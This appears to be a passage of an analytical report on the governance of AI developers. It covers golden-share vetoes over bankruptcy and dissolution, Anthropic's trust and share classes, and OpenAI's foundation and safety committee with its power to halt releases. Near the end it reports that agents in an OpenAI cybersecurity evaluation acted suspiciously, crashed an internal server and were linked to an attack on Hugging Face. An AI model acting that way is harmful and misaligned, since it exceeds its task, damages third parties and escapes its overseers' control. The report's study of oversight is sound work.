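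| *Pace Industries* (2020) | Investor with most of the preferred stock | Class vote on bankruptcy | Bankruptcy continued |

Apart from *Pace*, these cases support a fairly clear rule. A creditor cannot get a veto over bankruptcy by taking a token share, but an owner with a substantial investment can have one, even if the company also owes that owner money. King cites two further cases that favour owners. In *Squire Court Partners* (2017), the court distinguished between a creditor who negotiates a veto and owners who keep the decision for themselves. In *Global Ship Systems* (2007), the court let a holder with a 20 per cent stake block the filing even though it was also owed $18 million. None of these rulings sets a minimum ratio of equity to debt.

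The rule does not settle whether a purpose trust that holds a golden share in an AI developer can block a bankruptcy filing. The trust has lent nothing, so the concern about creditors extracting waivers does not apply. It has also invested little or nothing, so it lacks the stake that mattered in *Franchise Services*. A court could treat its veto as a legitimate choice by the company's owners, who agreed to it in the charter. But Walrath's reasoning in *Pace* did not depend on the holder being a creditor, so a judge who followed it could disregard the trust's refusal.

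The outcome may therefore depend on where the company files. *Franchise Services* binds bankruptcy courts in the Fifth Circuit. *Pace* was a trial-level ruling that other judges can reject, but a Delaware corporation can usually file in the Delaware court that issued it. A board that wants to escape a veto over bankruptcy has a reason to file there.

The courts also differ on whether a veto creates a duty to use it responsibly. In *Franchise Services*, the company argued that Boketo was a controlling shareholder and had breached its fiduciary duty by opposing the bankruptcy. According to Cole Schotz's *The Fifth Circuit Considers Enforceability of Blocking “Golden Share” Provisions*, the court found no proof of control, partly because the board had been willing to file without Boketo's consent. Even if Boketo had breached a duty, the filing would still have failed, and the company would have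 had to seek its remedy under state law. Under this approach, a veto holder can block a bankruptcy in bad faith and may face only a later lawsuit.

Sears Hometown also favours veto holders here, because even a controlling holder owes no fiduciary duty when it merely refuses to support a change. Walrath's ruling is hard to reconcile with that. If a Delaware appeals court resolved the conflict, Sears Hometown would be more likely to prevail, because it is the more detailed decision and comes from the Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Until then, the holder of a golden share can expect a challenge if it blocks a bankruptcy filing for reasons unrelated to the company's interests.

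A veto over voluntary bankruptcy filings does not stop creditors from filing an involuntary petition. Under certain conditions, they can put the company into bankruptcy this way without the consent of its board or shareholders. If an AI developer stopped paying for its computing, its suppliers could file such a petition.

### Deadlock and custodians

A court can intervene when people with equal power cannot agree. If two shareholders each own half of a joint venture, either can ask the Court of Chancery to end it, unless the charter or a written agreement rules this out. The court may then dissolve the company if they do not agree on a plan within three months or carry it out within a year.

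Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law lets the court respond to other deadlocks by appointing a custodian, who takes over some or all of the board's powers. The court can do this if shareholders are too divided to elect directors, or if a divided board threatens the business with irreparable harm and the shareholders can't end the division. The custodian's normal task is to continue the business rather than liquidate it.

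The best-known example is TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, could not agree on how to run it. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered a custodian to sell the company over Shawe's objection, even though it was solvent. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. Shawe won the auction, bought Elting's interest and kept the business going.

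A similar deadlock at an AI developer could end the same way. Suppose half the directors want to stop developing frontier models and the other half want to continue. A custodian could break the deadlock by selling the company to the highest bidder, who would probably want to use the models. Directors who hoped a stalemate would keep the company idle could instead lose control of it.

An ordinary veto is unlikely to count as a deadlock. If a class refuses to approve a dissolution, the directors can still run the company and the shareholders can still elect them.

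Another ground in section 226, however, could weaken a veto over dissolution. The court can appoint a custodian, who may liquidate the company, if the company has abandoned its business and failed within a reasonable time to dissolve, liquidate or distribute its assets. If a board had closed every laboratory and withdrawn every model, a shareholder who wanted the remaining money could use this ground against a class that refused to approve dissolution. Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers".

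### An AI developer that one class will not dissolve

Suppose an AI developer has nine directors and a charter that requires Class X shareholders' consent for dissolution. Six directors conclude that the company's models have become too dangerous and vote to dissolve it. Holders of 70 per cent of the votes agree, but Class X refuses. The company cannot validly file a certificate of dissolution, so it continues to exist.

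The board can still stop nearly all of the work, and even dismiss the staff, on its own authority unless the charter also protects those activities. The US government's golden share in US Steel gives some plants this kind of protection. If the Class X holders also elect a majority of the directors, they can replace those directors with people who will restart the work.

The board may be able to delete the model weights without a shareholder vote. The statute gives shareholders a vote on selling, leasing or exchanging substantially all of the assets, but it doesn't mention destroying them. Directors of a solvent public benefit corporation could argue that deletion serves its stated purpose. They would still have to act loyally and carefully, and shareholders would almost certainly sue over the loss of the company's most valuable property.

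An idle company still has to pay its bills. Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale shows that the company has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The total includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon Web Services and $31 billion for Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". Up to $86 billion more would go to two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Mowshowitz himself estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

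Even if the lower total were spread over seven to ten years, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A developer with that much money and no revenue could pay for the computing contracts for two to three years, ignoring its other costs. Class X could therefore keep the company in existence only for a limited time. When the money ran low, the directors would have to negotiate with the suppliers or file for bankruptcy, and the suppliers could try to force a filing.

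Whether Class X could block the directors' filing depends first on the charter's wording. The right in *Franchise Services* explicitly covered bankruptcy. A clause that mentioned only dissolution might not, since Delaware courts don't presume special rights that a charter leaves out. If the clause did mention bankruptcy, the outcome would depend on whether Class X represented a genuine investment, and perhaps on which court heard the case.

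If Class X later consented to the dissolution, the computing suppliers would become claimants. Most of the money would not be due yet, so the company would have to offer them security, such as cash set aside for future payments. A supplier could reject the offer within 120 days, and the Court of Chancery would then decide how much security was sufficient. The suppliers might not recover the full contract price, because they could rent the same chips to someone else. How much that reduced their claims would depend on the contracts and the demand for computing.

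Suppose the suppliers had $450 billion in contracts and could recover half by renting out the capacity, leaving claims of $225 billion. With $131.7 billion in cash and no other creditors, the company could pay about 59 cents of each dollar owed. The most obvious way to cover the $93 billion shortfall would be to sell the model weights.

This gives the suppliers a strong reason to oppose deletion. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a dissolution, and directors are protected from personal liability to claimants only if they follow the statute's rules on payment. If directors deleted weights that could have been sold to pay the company's debts, they would risk losing that protection. A supplier that expected the deletion could ask the court to appoint a receiver, who would take charge of the weights and normally sell them to pay the claims.

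In bankruptcy the company could reject its computing contracts. It would no longer have to perform them, but the suppliers would have claims for their losses. A trustee or the company's own management would still have to find money for creditors, and the model weights would be an obvious source.

A lender with a claim on the weights as collateral would be in an even stronger position. If the company defaulted, the lender could seize and sell them, and the statute would not require a shareholder vote. Class X might have a charter veto over asset sales, but if the clause took effect in August 2023 or later, it covers such a sale only if it expressly says so. Without that wording, Class X could block the dissolution but not the sale of the models.

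## Anthropic: the trust's share, the founders' share and the employees' shares

Anthropic divides control between a trust, which elects most of the directors, and its founders, who hold a narrow majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither needs a large financial stake to exercise that control. The trust has had its share since 2023. The founders received theirs when the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, under a structure that also gives employees a class of shares with votes on a few matters.

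### The trust's share in 2023

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock and issued it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that even in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors still have reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder with no money at stake. It expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and focus on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that managers tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of just rushing them to market.

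Class T's right to elect directors grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. AI Lab Watch, which obtained the charter from the state of Delaware, reports in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trustees gained the right to elect a third director in November 2024. A comment on the LessWrong copy of that post quotes the rule that the final stage would begin on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fundraising therefore gave the trustees the right to elect a majority two and a half years before the fixed date.

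The trustees were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but their choice, Jay Kreps, was not announced until May 2024.

Class T also had "protective provisions", which required Anthropic to notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but did not let the trustees veto them. One provision required five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock with half or more of the total voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2 per cent, since a buyer could take 49 per cent without any notice to the trustees.

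A notice right is more useful to a holder who can also replace directors. Five days' notice alone would only have let the trustees object to a sale. Once they could elect three of the five directors, they could also use that time to replace any of their directors who supported the sale with others who would vote against it.

### What it took to change the trust

The 2023 design let shareholders change the trust even if the trustees objected. Anthropic called this a failsafe because it thought such an unusual structure was unlikely to be right on the first try. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats, because the company expected to need fewer corrections over time and the stakes to grow. Morley and colleagues also list two ways to change the trust with the trustees' consent. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect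 a board majority, with the directors.

AI Lab Watch found the failsafe's thresholds in the charter. Shareholders could satisfy them in either of two ways.

| Period | Votes counted in three groups | All general votes counted together |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% |
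| From November 2025 | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | At least 85% |

Class T and non-voting preferred stock did not count under either method. The figures of 75 and 85 per cent apply only to the second method, and the first could require far fewer votes. Suppose the founders had 40 votes, the Series A investors 20 and the other preferred investors 40. Before November 2025, the first method would have needed 53 of the 100 votes: 21 from the founders, 11 from the Series A investors and 21 from the others. From that date it would have needed 70, still 15 fewer than the second method.

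The first method always needed the founders' support. The second did not explicitly require it, but investors could not reach 85 per cent without some of the founders' votes if the founders held more than 15 per cent. In a June article on a paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to terminate the trust a "kill switch". Under the thresholds then in the charter, investors could have used that power alone only if the founders together held no more than 15 per cent of the votes.

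The charter also required approval from at least 75 per cent of the board, or four directors on a board of five. When the trust elected one director, the other four could approve a change without that director. When it elected two, at least one of them had to agree, and from November 2024 a change needed at least two of the trust's three directors. The trustees could remove those directors, so they had a way to resist an amendment even if the shareholders voted for it.

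That protection covered the charter, but the trustees' powers and duties are in a separate Trust Agreement, which AI Lab Watch's writer could not obtain. Morley and colleagues describe a harmonised set of amendment procedures for the charter, the agreement and the company's main contracts with the trust, but do not mention the 75 per cent board vote. If the agreement had no such requirement, a supermajority of shareholders might have been able to change the trustees' powers and duties without the board's approval.

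### The charge that the trust was powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post by the same critic, appeared before the thresholds were public.

In that post, the critic argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The critic relied on the lawyers' account, which said that a large enough group of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the company and some long-standing shareholders could take the trustees to court to enforce the Trust Agreement.

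On the first point, the company and its lawyers had already explained that they regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted a way out if it failed. Morley and colleagues add that the supermajority protects shareholders against the trustees. On enforcement, they cite Delaware's purpose trust statute, which permits the arrangement. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its founding document has to give someone else the power to enforce it.

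The critic's view softened after reading the charter. AI Lab Watch reports no major problems in it, though the writer thought the Trust Agreement still held crucial answers. A later update to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* tentatively calls the thresholds "super reasonable". An independent person had also told the writer that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but the writer had not verified this.

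Once the trust could elect three of the five directors, who could hold up a charter amendment, "powerless" was too strong a word for it. The critic was right, however, that outsiders could not check the claim of independence without the Trust Agreement.

The failsafe in the old charter may have been unworkable, which is relevant to the new charter. The critic read one clause as barring Anthropic from disempowering the holder of Class T stock while the stock existed, and another as letting the stock exist until the trust chose to convert it. On that reading the failsafe could never work, though the critic suspected that the reading was wrong. But the class vote under section 242 of the Delaware Code raises the same difficulty, because the trustees held all the Class T stock and could have voted no.

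The charter calls the supermajority the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which suggests how shareholders could have overcome the class vote. Those who reached the threshold may have been able to transfer the stock to a new holder, who would then consent to the amendment. They might also have changed the Trust Agreement so that the trustees had to consent.

### The five classes since the listing

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, including 23.65 million that the founders sold, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. The company now has five classes of common stock.

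The public can buy **Class A** shares, each of which has one vote and a claim on the company's value. Together, these shares have 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot swing a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote", as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. That is true when the founders agree and a simple majority is enough. Class A holders could still block a proposal that needed more than 50.1 per cent of the votes, or one that needed their approval as a separate class.

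**Class N** shares have economic value but no general vote, and they go mainly to strategic business partners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, names Google and Amazon, and says that the class also keeps a "Public Benefit Fund" from voting. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Class N holders can still vote when the law requires it. Section 242 requires such a class vote, so Google and Amazon could vote on an amendment that damaged the rights of Class N, but not on an ordinary merger. Class N shares usually become Class A shares when their holder transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer.

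**Class E** is for employees other than the founders. It has no economic rights and votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz says that employees hold it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that it expires when the founders' share does. It is likely meant partly to let employees give away their wealth without giving up all their influence. If Class E votes on changes to Class T, it could matter a great deal to the trust.

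**Class T** is now a single share that lets the trust elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. It has no economic rights and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Mowshowitz says one of the trust's seats works differently from the rest. The trust's directors can still be a minority of the sitting directors if some of its seats are empty. For example, if a board had nine seats and the trust left two of its five empty, its three directors would be outnumbered by the other four.

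Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have a fully independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

**Class F** is also a single share. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders, and carries a fixed 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors to seats other than the trust's. The share has no economic rights.

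The founders' control therefore does not depend on how many Class A shares they own. Financial Express lists their Class A holdings at the end of September 2026, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and shares they vote for others. At the listing price, these holdings were worth about $141 billion, a little under a tenth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they gave away 80 per cent of the 1.7 billion shares, they would keep about 340 million, and the Class F share would still have 50.1 per cent of the votes.

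### How seven founders cast one vote

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the company's votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela need two other founders to form a majority. Protos points out that Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, has no vote because he is not a member.

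The founders may also vote their own Class A shares as they like. A founder outvoted four to three can vote those shares against the Class F share, but doing so cannot change the outcome of a simple majority vote.

Libnanews reports that if the founders reach no majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum. If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side always has at least four votes, so a deadlock requires an abstention, an absence, a vacancy or a choice among more than two options.

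Proportional voting lets the other shareholders decide, but turnout still matters when a proposal needs a majority of all votes. Suppose 60 per cent of the Class A votes cast favour a merger. If only half of the Class A shares vote, their votes in favour make up about 15 per cent of the company's total votes, and the Class F share adds about 30 per cent. The total is 45 per cent, so the merger fails. If 70 per cent of the Class A shares vote, the total rises to 51 per cent and the merger passes.

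Libnanews reports that some decisions need the agreement of more than a simple majority of the founders, but it does not name the decisions or the threshold, or say how Founder LLC must vote if too few founders agree. If Founder LLC had to vote against the proposal, a minority of founders would have a veto. With a threshold of five out of seven, any three founders could defeat a merger or dissolution that every other shareholder supported, and with a threshold of six, any two could. If the Class F votes instead followed the Class A votes, the same disagreement would leave the decision to investors.

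### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share's sunset depends on the number of founders, not on a date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The two periods total 540 days, or about 18 months. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

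Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. A majority requires three founders when five remain, but only two when three remain. If the normal voting rule continued through the 450 days, two founders together could control the company's general votes, and a sole remaining founder might do so alone.

Libnanews does not define an "eligible" founder, and the definition could matter in a dispute over safety. If founders lost eligibility on leaving the company, the board could start the 90-day period by dismissing five of the seven. This would give the trust's directors an indirect way to end the founders' voting control, though it would take about 18 months and Anthropic would lose most of its leaders. If dismissed founders stayed eligible, the Class F share would remain in place.

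Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders decide general matters and elect the directors outside the trust's seats. The board also divides into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only one group faces election each year. An investor who won every contest would need three annual elections to replace all the directors whom Class A shareholders elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

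The trust keeps its appointment right after the founders' share ends, as long as Class T still exists. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust would then be the strongest single holder, but it would have no vote on a merger or dissolution, and its directors would have to persuade public shareholders instead of four founders.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

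Mowshowitz also writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If his reading is right, they must be able to change or remove the Class T right itself, because neither Class F nor Class E can elect or remove the trust's directors, and they cannot reverse a board decision by shareholder vote.

The current threshold may be 85 per cent, but this is not established. The old thresholds counted Series A and other preferred stock, while all five classes in the new structure are common stock, so the formula cannot have carried over unchanged. Libnanews confirms that Class T has its own amendment conditions but does not give them.

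Employees might matter if changing Class T needed 85 per cent of the votes, counted as on general matters. The Class F share would supply 50.1 points, so the founders would need another 34.9 of the 49.9 points held by Class A, or about 70 per cent of that class. If the founders themselves held a tenth of Class A, they would still need two-thirds of the rest, and public investors could easily refuse. If Class E also voted on this question, employees could supply some of the missing votes without owning an equivalent number of ordinary shares.

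Even then, the board would have to adopt a resolution before the charter could be amended. The trust's directors hold most of the authorised seats, so the founders and employees would need some of those directors to support the change. Class T would also have its class vote, so the founders and employees would then need either the trustees' consent or a way to move or redirect the Class T share.

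The founders and employees may have a more direct route through the Trust Agreement, which a supermajority of shareholders could amend in 2023 without the trustees' consent. If shareholders still have that power and can use it without a board vote, and if Class E shares now count toward the supermajority, the founders and employees might be able to replace the trustees or rewrite their instructions. Mowshowitz's reading would then be correct. That reading is plausible because Class E votes on special matters and ends together with the founders' share, as one would expect if Anthropic designed the two to work together, but the published thresholds are not enough to prove it.

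KSL reports that the prospectus also allows for Class T to disappear, with the stated aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose directors who believed that building models faster served the public benefit purpose.

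### Who must agree to what

The table combines the reported rights with Delaware's ordinary rules. It assumes that the trust has filled its seats and that the founders' share is still in force.

| Decision | Board approval | Shareholder approval | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a model | Managers can act under the board's direction, or the board can order it | None | Which halts managers must refer to the board |
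| Remove the chief executive | A board majority, which the trust's directors can supply | None | Whether dismissal ends a founder's vote in Founder LLC |
| Merge the company | A board majority | Normally a majority of all votes, which Class F can supply or deny | Whether more than four founders must agree, and whether Class E votes |
| Change the charter in general | A board resolution | Normally a majority of all votes, plus any class whose special rights suffer | Which clauses need a larger majority |
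| Change the Class T right | A board resolution, with a possible supermajority | Special amendment terms, plus a Class T vote under section 242 | The threshold, the role of Class E and any route through the Trust Agreement |
| Dissolve the company | A majority of the whole board | A majority of all votes, which Class F can supply or deny | Whether more than four founders must agree |

The trust has a direct vote on only one of these decisions, a change to its own rights. As NDTV Profit explains, it cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It can elect directors who might, and the founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to keep him in office.

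Dissolution is different because either the founders or the trust's directors can block it without needing an explicit veto clause. If the trust's directors decided to close Anthropic, any four founders could use the Class F share to defeat the proposal in the shareholder vote. If the founders wanted to close it, the trust's directors could decline to adopt the resolution.

Either the trust's directors or the founders who manage the company could halt training without the other's agreement. The founders would have no shareholder vote to reverse a halt the directors ordered, but the board could tell the founders to resume a run they had stopped.

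Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so shareholders could hardly claim that a halt surprised them. It is less certain that the directors would order one. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its AI. Directors who accepted that view could conclude that continuing development would serve the mission better than halting it.

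If they ordered a halt and the founders objected, the founders' main formal recourse would be to change the trust's right or its trustees. If that change required a board vote and a high voting threshold, the halt could last as long as the trust supported it. If shareholders could amend the Trust Agreement directly, and employees sided with the founders, the halt might last only until they had gathered enough votes.

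## OpenAI: the foundation's share class and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, and a committee of the foundation's board can order the company to halt a release. The foundation's rights over the company's board come from a special share class, while the committee's power comes partly from a contract. Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's board and cannot order a halt itself.

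### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control and that everyone would hold ordinary stock.

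The change took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26 per cent of the equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

The foundation holds Class N stock, which carries its special rights over the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board, and describes Class N as a single special share. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate of incorporation authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The one share above the round number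 is probably the Class N share.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware influenced these terms because they supervise charities. Each agreed not to object to the deal after obtaining a list of commitments. The commitments California obtained are in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's are largely the same and appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

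### Appointing directors and removing them

The memorandum gives the foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. Delaware's list makes the same distinction. Other shareholders can also remove directors, though some accounts, including Transformer's, present both powers as exclusive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and public-interest lawyers, cites the certificate's rule that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, but that shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

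The foundation's ordinary shares make such a removal difficult. If every share has one vote on it and the threshold is two-thirds of all votes, a removal that the foundation opposes would need about 90 per cent of the other shareholders' votes (66.7 of their 74 percentage points). Microsoft could then defeat the attempt by siding with the foundation.

That protection weakens as the foundation's stake shrinks. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, so the new investors received about 14 per cent of the company. If the foundation bought none of those shares, its stake fell to about 22 per cent, and removing a director would now take about 86 per cent of the other shareholders' votes. If the foundation sold all its shares, it would take only 67 per cent. Bracy and Aguilar are right that the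 foundation could appoint directors without owning any equity, but those directors would be easier to remove.

Investors who remove a director cannot choose the replacement. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, and the foundation would fill all three seats. Still, Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use the right against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The foundation might then avoid appointing people whom investors would expect to halt a profitable project.

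OpenAI also made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Its October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, and the board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. With eight nonemployee directors, a dismissal would take six votes, so three directors could block it. The foundation could replace directors who refused, because the annual limit on removals applies only to the other shareholders.

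### Giving up Class N

The foundation has these powers "so long as" it holds Class N stock, and under the memorandum the foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. In making that decision, the directors would owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and the public, not to OpenAI Group's investors.

They would also have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ended the foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The clause does not mention surrendering the share, though doing so would probably count as a change of control. The notice gives the attorney general time to examine the plan and perhaps go to court, but not the power to veto it.

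Some of the memorandum's protections might remain if the foundation lost Class N. The clauses on appointments and consents apply only while the foundation holds Class N, but those on the safety committee and the mission have no such condition. Without Class N, the foundation might therefore still be able to halt a release, but it could no longer replace directors who ignored the order.

### Mergers, charter changes and dissolution

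OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of action as long as the foundation holds Class N shares. The table lists these alongside related actions that the memorandum's wording may not cover.

| Act that needs the foundation's approval | What may fall outside it |
|---|---|
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | Changes to other internal policies, including those on model safety |
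| Amending the charter article that states the mission | A new interpretation of the same words |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Dissolution, bankruptcy and some licences |
| Issuing more Class N shares | Nothing obvious |
| Issuing or creating stock that votes on the election of directors | Class B stock for acquisitions and similar deals, and an increase in authorised Class B shares |
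| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Changes that harm every class alike |

OpenAI Group needs the foundation's approval for a merger or sale before signing a definitive agreement, so a buyer cannot present the foundation with a signed contract and press it to consent. The foundation's Class N shares also carry the statutory class vote on charter amendments that damage their special rights, whether or not the harm is disproportionate.

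The memorandum does not define a "Deemed Liquidation Event". In venture-capital charters the term normally means a merger or sale that pays investors as though the company had been liquidated, and it usually excludes an actual dissolution. If OpenAI's certificate follows that usage, Class N carries no explicit veto over dissolution. The foundation can still prevent a dissolution by replacing the directors who support it.

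The foundation would find it harder to dissolve OpenAI Group than to keep it open. The company's directors could adopt a resolution to dissolve it, but the shareholders would also have to approve. If all the equity voted equally, the foundation, with 26 per cent, would need just over 24 more percentage points from the other shareholders, most of whom would lose money in a dissolution.

The clause on asset sales gives the foundation a say in any sale of "material assets", which covers more than the sales that require a shareholder vote by statute and could include the sale of a single important model. As set out in the memorandum, the clause has no exception for a company that is closing. The foundation could therefore refuse to let a careless buyer have the model weights during a closure, though unpaid creditors would probably challenge the refusal in court.

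### Microsoft's position

Any consent rights Microsoft has are much less visible than the foundation's. The California memorandum lists only acts that need the foundation's approval, and OpenAI's description of its structure gives the size of Microsoft's stake but mentions no veto. Microsoft could still have consent rights by private contract, and OpenAI Group's certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, whose terms could include class votes.

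Microsoft's ordinary shares gave it 27 per cent of the votes at the recapitalization. Under the majority rule, it could not defeat a merger or dissolution alone, but it could with the holders of another 23 per cent. Microsoft and the foundation together held 53 per cent, enough to defeat any such proposal or to approve one that the board had put forward. If neither bought shares in the March 2026 round, their combined holding fell to about 45 per cent.

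Microsoft can also affect a shutdown through its rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights used to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Not For Private Gain reports that the exclusion ended with the restructuring. If OpenAI decided not to release an AGI system, Microsoft might still be able to use the technology, depending on its licence.

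### The power to order a stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee can require OpenAI Group to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a model's release.

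If the committee had a veto, a release could not go ahead without its consent, but with this power to order a stop, the release goes ahead unless the members notice the danger, meet and act in time. However, the committee can also order a stop to activities that did not require permission.

The committee appears to have both kinds of right. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the company and the foundation. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the foundation board's September 2024 resolution setting out the committee's authority.

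Accounts differ on who decides whether OpenAI releases a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker also distinguishes between the safety committee's right to intervene and its use of that right. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. The two accounts are compatible if a release needs the chief executive's approval and the committee can then overrule that decision.

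It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its approval right could cover a decision to begin or resume a dangerous training run. But the memorandum names halting a release as the most severe measure the committee can require, and OpenAI could argue that halting training exceeds that limit.

If OpenAI Group ignored the approval right, the foundation could sue for breach of contract, and section 122(18) of the Delaware Code would support its claim. Replacing the company's directors would be quicker, if the foundation still held its Class N shares.

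### Evidence that the committee has used its power

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had met no resistance when it used its authority. Its requests for information before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. His testimony suggests that releases normally wait for the committee, as they would under a veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, could not find out when or why the committee made the two formal requests.

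Kolter described two requests, both of which OpenAI accepted. They came before his testimony, but could date from either 2024 or 2025. His evidence supports the claim that the safety committee can delay a release, but does not show what would happen if the chief executive refused.

OpenAI's decisions before the July attack on Hugging Face raise doubts about how much the committee learns in time. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier problems. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

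A power to halt releases would not have stopped this attack, because it happened during an internal evaluation. The committee would have had to intervene under its broader and less defined authority over model development. Not For Private Gain's account, which runs to early September, records no order from the committee in 2026 to halt a release or a training run. The committee may have made private requests of the kind Kolter described.

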